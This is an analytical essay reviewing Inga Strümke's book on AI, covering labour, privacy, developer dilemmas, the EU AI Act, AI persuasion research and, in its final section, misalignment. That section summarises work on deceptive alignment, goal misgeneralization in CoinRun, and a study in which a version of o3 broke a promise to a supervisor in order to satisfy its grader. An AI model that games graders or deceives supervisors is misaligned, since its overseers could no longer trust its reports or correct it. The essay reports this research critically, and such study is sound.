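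Strümke rejects a common picture of automation, in which people live on an island as the water rises and end up clinging to the highest peaks. She objects that the people in the picture can neither swim nor build boats, whereas real societies can decide what they do with a technology. No loom, she writes, ever walked into a factory and demanded the workers' jobs. The picture goes back to Hans Moravec, whose paradox came up earlier, and he did suggest building arks. His water stood for what machines can do, while Strümke's objection concerns what happens to people as a result. She is right that retraining, taxes and welfare make a large difference to that, and she acknowledges that someone has to pay for people to learn new skills.

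More than money is at stake, because many people now see their job as part of who they are, and "What do you do?" is among the first things they ask a stranger. Strümke writes that a program that makes equally good pictures is a serious threat to artists if their worth lies in their pictures, but no threat at all if they have worth simply as human beings. The second view settles the question of worth, but artists still need to earn a living.

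### What trivial data reveal

Fosse, who reviewed the book together with one on AI in medicine, says the danger to privacy comes from data about seemingly trivial things, which expose people to targeted advertising and manipulation. As an invented example, suppose one user in ten has a gambling problem, so the odds are 1 to 9. Five harmless habits, such as being online at three in the morning, are each twice as common among these users than among others. For someone with all five habits, the odds rise to 2⁵ = 32 to 9, a probability of 78 per cent, even if that person has never told anyone about gambling. Real habits overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

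Michal Kosinski and colleagues tried this in 2013 with the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85 per cent of the time.

A service can use such predictions to keep people watching. In Norwegian SciTech News' *The danger of AI is that it's so good* (2024), Strümke calls this "worse than coercion", because the recommendations fit so well that people can't resist them. That goes too far, since she hardly uses social media herself, apart from Instagram (though she adds that she is too busy anyway). But she makes a good point that the data collection is legal because nearly everyone has clicked the button that permits it.

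In chapter 6, Strümke writes that many existing rules reach both too far and not far enough. She is referring to laws in general that were written before machine learning took off, and her example is the insurance law, whose aim she calls sensible. One 2026 review misreads this as a judgment that data protection laws are both restrictive and ineffective. She was positive about the GDPR itself in 2024, crediting it with giving people more control over their data and inspiring similar laws elsewhere.

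The GDPR has also had more effect than the remark about clicking suggests. In July 2023 the Norwegian data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements by users' behaviour without valid consent, and then fined it a million kroner a day for continuing. That autumn the European authorities extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area (EEA), which joins Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to the EU's market. Meta responded by letting users choose between consenting and paying for a version without advertisements. Most users still had to click a button, but the law had forced a very large company to change its business.

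### Why careful developers lose

A company that collects less data than its competitors may earn less. Strümke analysed this kind of problem two years before the book came out, in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021). The paper starts with a developer who notices that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it would make the tool perform worse. The developer can tell the managers, but they may dismiss the concern and threaten to hire someone else. Society wants ethical AI, the company wants to survive in its market, and the developer wants ethical AI but wants a salary more.

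Companies face the same problem with each other. This makes it a collective action problem, because when each company makes the choice that is best for itself, all of them end up worse off. The numbers in this table are illustrative. In each cell, the first is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

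If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both are fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

A fine can change this. If the fine for going fast is 2 points, A gets only 2 by going fast when B is careful, and −1 when B also goes fast, so A does better by being careful in both cases. If the authority catches only half the offenders, the expected fine is 1 and being careful no longer has an advantage. If the authority can fine A but not B, A is careful and gets 0 while B goes fast and gets 4.

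Strümke and colleagues accept that laws are necessary but don't think they are enough, because laws come after the harm, burden small firms more than large ones, and leave grey areas for companies to exploit. They propose a binding professional code like the one doctors have, so that a developer who refuses unethical work is not replaced by one who accepts it. They argue that if no company can find developers willing to do such work, the companies' dilemma disappears too.

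The comparison with medicine is optimistic, because most countries require a licence to practise medicine, while anyone may write software. The plan also depends on companies needing people who are willing to do the work, and they need fewer as AI agents take it over. A professional code could still protect the people who decide whether a product is ready, but it looks less like a complete solution in 2026 than it did in 2021.

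### Someone has to decide

Hundreds of ethical guidelines for AI already exist, but Strümke writes that none is concrete enough to apply directly. Companies are therefore left to settle hard questions themselves. Mercedes appeared to do so in October 2016, when one of its managers was quoted in an interview as saying that if a self-driving car can save at least one person for certain, it should save the one inside. A few days later, Mercedes said he had been misquoted.

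She contrasts such decisions with an online experiment, the Moral Machine, which asked people around the world whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Preferences varied between cultures, but people everywhere tended to favour the young. A German ethics commission, however, had ruled out any distinction by age in 2017. A public body may therefore have good reason to reject what most people say they prefer, which is an argument for having such a body. But these dilemmas give a misleading picture of self-driving cars. The car that hit Elaine Herzberg failed to predict where she was going, so it never got as far as comparing one life with another.

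Strümke wants Norway to have what she loosely calls an algorithm authority, which would check data-driven systems and settle doubtful cases consistently across the country. She points to the Netherlands, where auditors examined nine algorithms in public use in 2022 and found that six fell short of basic requirements. Most lawyers she has talked to dislike the idea because they think no single body could know enough about both classrooms and oil platforms. Developers reply that the learning methods are the same in both places. She thinks each side is partly right. A body that understood the methods but not the oil platform could easily miss the consequences of a model's errors, so it would need to work with the sector's own inspectors.

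She also expects clear rules to help developers. Norwegian institutions avoid useful tools because they fear making a mistake, and she compares this to traffic, which flows better with rules because everyone knows what to expect. However, a rule for AI may be out of date before it applies. This is less of a problem in traffic, where cars from 1990 and 2020 both stop at a red light.

Her other comparison is between the AI Act and the war of the currents, the fight in the late 1880s and early 1890s over how to power American cities. Thomas Edison sold direct current, and George Westinghouse sold alternating current. Edison's side warned the public that alternating current was deadly, and an engineer named Harold Brown killed dogs with it to prove the point. Alternating current won anyway because it was cheaper to send over long distances.

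Strümke introduces the subject with a hotel in Kathmandu, where the owner told her not to plug in her phone herself because the grid was so unstable that an unlucky guest could lose an arm. That same week, the AI researcher Andrew Ng had announced that AI was the new electricity. She agreed, but also took the comparison as a warning that the technology benefits people who can make it work for them and is dangerous for people who must accept whatever they are given. Regulation did not stop electricity from spreading. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor quoted in Fortune (2024), calls it probably the most regulated industry in American history, yet still an innovative one. The war of the currents is also a reason to write the rules carefully, since the loudest safety warnings came from a company that wanted to ruin its competitor.

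### The AI Act

The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024. That day, Strümke texted Dalen that a bit more ceremony would have been nice. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk.

| Risk | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | harmful manipulation, social scoring, most live face recognition by police in public places | ban, since February 2025 |
| High | hiring, exams, credit checks, courts | risk management, documentation, human oversight |
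| Limited | chatbots, generated images | people must be able to tell that it is AI |
| Minimal | spam filters, video games | no special duties |

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

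Some uses are hard to place in the Act's risk categories. In his foreword, Dalen says that young Norwegians asked Snapchat's chatbot how to vote in the parliamentary election of November 2022, and that the Act treats this as high risk. Norway held no parliamentary election in 2022, and Snapchat launched the chatbot in 2023, so he probably means the local elections held that year. His classification is also doubtful, because the high-risk category covers systems *intended* to influence votes, and Snapchat could reply that it built the chatbot for small talk.

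The Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In Norway the Act also has to be incorporated into the EEA Agreement and Norwegian law. The government sent out a draft law for consultation in June 2025 and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026, with the communications authority, Nkom, coordinating inspectors from different sectors. This arrangement is close to a compromise between the developers and the lawyers Strümke describes. Rognsvåg reports that in October 2026 the jury for her prize still thought AI was far ahead of its regulation.

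The most serious objection to the Act is that it is too slow for what it regulates. The Commission wrote the first draft in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The main duties for hiring tools will apply more than six years after that draft. Critics in business add that the cost of compliance falls hardest on small firms, much as Strümke and colleagues predicted. The EU has responded to both complaints by postponing duties, which gives firms time but leaves job applicants unprotected for longer. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warns that this turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting standards. Strümke had hoped that other countries would copy the AI Act as they had copied the GDPR, but the repeated delays give them less reason to do so.

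### When persuasion becomes cheap

The book argues for an informed public partly on democratic grounds. Strümke writes in the preface that people must take part in the debate if AI is to follow European values rather than commercial interests elsewhere. On its page for the English edition, SAP Press describes AI as either a way to spread knowledge or a weapon that deepens polarisation. In 2024 Strümke told Norwegian SciTech News that influencing an election no longer takes a large organisation, only enough computers. She described a Russian method of bombarding people with contradictory claims until they give up, which works without convincing anybody. She was undecided then about whether any of this was really new.

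Strümke made a fuller argument in her prize speech in October 2026. She said democracy has depended on friction, meaning that some actions, including persuasion, took time, skill or labour. It has also depended on people sharing roughly the same picture of the world and a single public debate. Now, she argued, everyone can live in the version of reality they like best, and there are hundreds of thousands of debates that nobody can follow.

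As an example of this friction, one canvasser would need about 167,000 hours, or nearly a hundred years of full-time work, to hold a million ten-minute conversations. A language model can hold them all in an afternoon. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026) describes another case, in which political groups use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures. A long list of signatures used to be evidence that many people cared enough to collect them.

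The premise of a shared picture of the world is weaker. For much of the 20th century, Norway's newspapers belonged to political parties, and a Labour voter and a Conservative could read different accounts of the same strike. But they at least knew the other paper existed and could buy it.

Strümke also said that research shows language models are more persuasive than people. In the largest test of their persuasive power, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive set-up moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than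 a written message, and over a third of the effect remained after a month.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average, which counts against the fear that profiling makes people easy to steer. Using many factual claims worked much better, but the claims became less reliable as their number grew. When the researchers told GPT-4o to pack in information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

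The study had no human persuaders, so it can't confirm that models are more persuasive than people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, in online debates with 900 Americans. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal details about its opponent, but without them the difference was too small to be sure of. This supports Strümke's claim, but in a narrower setting than she implied. Participants in both experiments had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a campaign still has to get voters to start the conversation and stay in it.

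In the same speech, Strümke said that many political accounts on X went quiet after Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres. If this is true, it suggests that the accounts were automated, but it does not suggest that anyone believed what they posted.

### What she recommends

Strümke's first remedy is knowledge. She told ASUG that she wrote for everyone because "AI affects all of society, and society consists of everybody". All 169 members of the Norwegian parliament received the book as a summer present. Her second remedy is regulation, with an authority that makes hard decisions so that individual programmers don't have to. Her third is deliberate political choice. In October she said that Norway influences no part of the world's AI development, and should therefore steer itself rather than only try to protect itself. Norway can't make a laboratory in California slow down, but it can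 pay for retraining, decide which systems its schools and hospitals buy, and fine companies that break its rules, as it did with Meta.

The three remedies depend on each other. In a press release about her prize, which Rognsvåg quotes, Strümke said that most frontier research happens behind closed doors, so the public learns mainly what the companies choose to publish or what former employees reveal. She wants independent researchers to fill the gap, but they need models to study. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office examine general-purpose models and appoint outside experts to help. That power covers models on the European market, but Strümke pointed out in her speech that nobody outside OpenAI had access to the models that wrote its October manuscripts.

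## Superintelligence and machines whose goals differ from ours

The last chapter of Strümke's book deals with machines that surpass people and the goals such machines might have. She finished the book before OpenAI's October manuscripts, which contain work that few mathematicians could match. The contents list from SAP Press shows about seven pages on "Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence" and another seven on "Machine Goals, Human Goals, and Mesa-Optimization". Chapter 7, on attacks against machine learning, ends with a passage called "Autonomy and Control". The publishers' free samples omit all three passages, so this report can identify their topics from the headings but cannot describe her arguments.

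In his foreword to the German edition, Dalen praises her for conveying the risks seriously without describing a possible end of the world. But SAP Press advertises the English edition as covering risks "both ethical and existential", and "existential" usually means threatening humanity's survival. Both descriptions may be right, since an author can explain how a machine comes to pursue the wrong goal without describing human extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more direct in a book with nearly the same title, *Tänkande maskiner*. Its afterword, *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (2023), says that AI could bring almost unlimited good or the extinction of humanity.

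In this debate, general intelligence means AI that can do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes this as the stated goal of the leading AI companies. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in practically every field. AlphaZero was neither, because it could only play board games.

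Nobody can say in detail how a superintelligence would harm people. Resvoll reports in *Kan KI utslette oss?* (2026) that Kristian Wold of Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), a Norwegian non-profit, compares predicting this to guessing how Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess. If Wold could foresee every move, he would be as good as Carlsen. He can foresee that he would lose, but only because he knows that Carlsen is trying to win. It is much less clear what a machine is trying to do, if anything.

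### How training can produce an unintended goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In their account, developers set a goal for the training, such as a high score in a game. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights and keeps the changes that raise the score. The score depends only on the model's behavior, not on how the model produces it.

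Some models may score well by following learned rules of thumb. Others may do so by running a search of their own, comparing possible actions and picking the one that ranks highest by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, using a Greek word for "below", because its search runs one level below the training algorithm's search. The criterion is the model's own goal. No programmer wrote it, and it survived training because it led to good scores.

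But agents with different goals can get the same scores. In their example, an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would behave identically in these mazes, so their scores would match even after a million of them. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first agent would go to the door and the second to the chair.

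Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for passing on genes but produced people who care about other things and may decide not to have children. They admit that the comparison would not hold up under close scrutiny. The most worrying case they describe is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal works out what training rewards and behaves well so that training won't change its goal. Such a model would pass any test it recognised as a test. This was theory in 2019, and they wrote that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

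### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real case of an agent learning the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

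An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it now and then, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek the coin out.

More varied training can fix this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find it anywhere. But developers have to know what to vary. In a maze game, Langosco's team trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped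 relying on the corner. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It had learned the colour rather than the shape, and a developer who had not thought of that difference would not have tested for it.

These agents kept their skills but applied them to the wrong thing. That doesn't make them mesa-optimizers, because the term refers to how a model works inside. A program with two fixed rules, "run right" and "jump if something is in the way", would also run past the coin without planning anything. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer already did that search.

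Langosco and colleagues therefore define an agent's goal as what its behaviour appears to aim at. An agent may not even have a single goal. In theirs, the part that chooses moves had learned to go right, while the part that predicts reward had learned to value the place at the end of the level.

Whether an agent plans matters for safety. A program with two rules gets stuck at the first obstacle the rules don't cover, whereas a planner looks for a way around the obstacle, which might be a person trying to switch the planner off.

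### Language models that aim at the grader

Language models can plan, and they often write their plans out before acting. Their goals are harder to determine. Developers train them partly by having them attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and scoring each attempt with an automated grader. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As with doors and red things, both behaviors earn the same score as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

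In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a large set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The researchers used training because a model might disbelieve claims placed in its instructions or recognise a test.

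Each copy then got a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise or finish the task, but not both. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
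|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version kept its promise mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and what the leadership wanted mattered much less. In one transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the model reasoned that the tests would fail without the tool, decided to promise never to use it, and then used it.

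The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The increase was weaker on some tasks than on others, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. The percentages also don't measure how often a released model lies, since these versions had no safety training.

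More varied training corrected the agent's behaviour in CoinRun, but it may not correct this problem. A model that accurately predicts what the grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too. If developers penalise it for a lie, it may learn only that the grader checks for honesty in that situation. The study also does not establish why a model follows the grader. The model may pursue high scores for their own sake, or it may seek them to protect some other goal, which would be deceptive alignment.

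Looking inside the model, which is Strümke's own field, may help. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic studied its model Claude Fable 5 with probes similar to those Strümke used on chess networks. The probes showed that the model internally distinguished tasks whose grading is easy to cheat from tasks where cheating is harder. When Anthropic's researchers counteracted the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training score fell. An intervention like this can show that a network uses a concept, which a probe alone cannot do.

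### An urgent danger or a distraction

Evan Hubinger now leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Resvoll reports that Hubinger puts the risk of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at MIRI, which supported Hubinger's 2019 paper, expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the risk is "not zero" and that saying anything more would be guessing.

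Michael Riegler, a professor of AI at OsloMet, does not believe that AI will cause extinction. He told Resvoll that the estimates vary widely, rest on weak data and often come from people who lack expertise in the relevant fields. He is right that the data are weak, because there are no past cases to count. A virologist also knows better than an AI researcher how hard it is to make a deadly virus, one of the routes to extinction that Wold mentions. But weak data don't make a risk small, and Hubinger is an expert on how training shapes a model's goals. Riegler thinks people should take the risk seriously but calmly.

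Other critics suspect that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the warnings have returned just as these companies prepare to sell shares to the public. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep humanity safe. The suspected motives are relevant, but they don't settle whether the warnings are true. They also don't fit everyone, since Jacob Coxon had just quit Anthropic when his accusations fuelled the debate in September 2026.

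Benthall also argues that everyday harms are much more likely. He calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by the value of what is at stake and by how vulnerable it is. On that formula, a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 80 million deaths, more than most everyday harms add up to. Everyday harms are therefore the greater risk only if the probability of extinction is very small, and nobody can measure that probability.

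Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who heads an AI research centre at the University of Agder, told Resvoll that AI has quickly become much more powerful but is still unreliable, so it matters how many tasks people hand over to it. In his view, the risk arises both when systems act on their own and when people trust them too much. Both happened in Uber's car, where the computer controlled the brakes and the driver trusted it enough to look down. Limiting what a system may do without a person's approval makes such accidents less likely and also restricts a model that has learned the wrong goal.

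### Should machines do everything they can do?

Strümke's statements from 2026 are close to Granmo's. She told ASUG that people trust AI too much and invest too little in alignment and evaluation, and she called the situation with rogue AI agents "disconcerting and pretty embarrassing for the companies behind". Asked how far AI will surpass people, she gave no date, but said the safe thing is to plan for machines being able to outperform us at every task. She said we can then ask "should they?" and what would happen to people, culture and the environment if they did.

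Whether that assumption is safe depends on the decision. If the machines fall short, a government that prepared to retrain half the workforce will have wasted money, but patients will die if it stopped training doctors. The collective action problem also complicates her follow-up question, because a company that decides machines should not do a task may lose to one that lets them.

Strümke was blunter in her prize speech. She said that people built the digital world and have now made a technology that is native to it, and that it is probably only a matter of time before we are no longer in charge there. She also said that the system the technology works in is scary, not the technology itself. The coin experiment counts against this, because the agent learned the wrong goal even though nobody was cutting corners or chasing profit. Competition can push a company to release a faulty model, but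 it does not explain how the fault arose.

As a physicist, Strümke wants to understand how the universe works, and machines that work perfectly well may one day find answers that people could not. In the speech, she also asked whether knowledge is valuable when someone can use it, or only because humans have it.

Recent results in mathematics make the question more pressing. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) describes results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. According to Andreas Maier's "The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims..." (December 2026), OpenAI used a machine-checked proof on 24 November to settle how few steps the computation needs in the standard model.

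When a computer checks a proof, it confirms that every step follows from the ones before. People can then be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why, and engineers can use an algorithm that none of them understands. So knowledge can be useful even if no human has it. Understanding is useful too, because someone who knows why a method works can see where else it might work. Someone also has to check that the machine proved the statement people wanted proved, which the proof checker cannot do. Strümke thinks knowledge in people's heads is more important than ever. One practical reason is that people who no longer understand a field are badly placed to decide whether machines should take it over.
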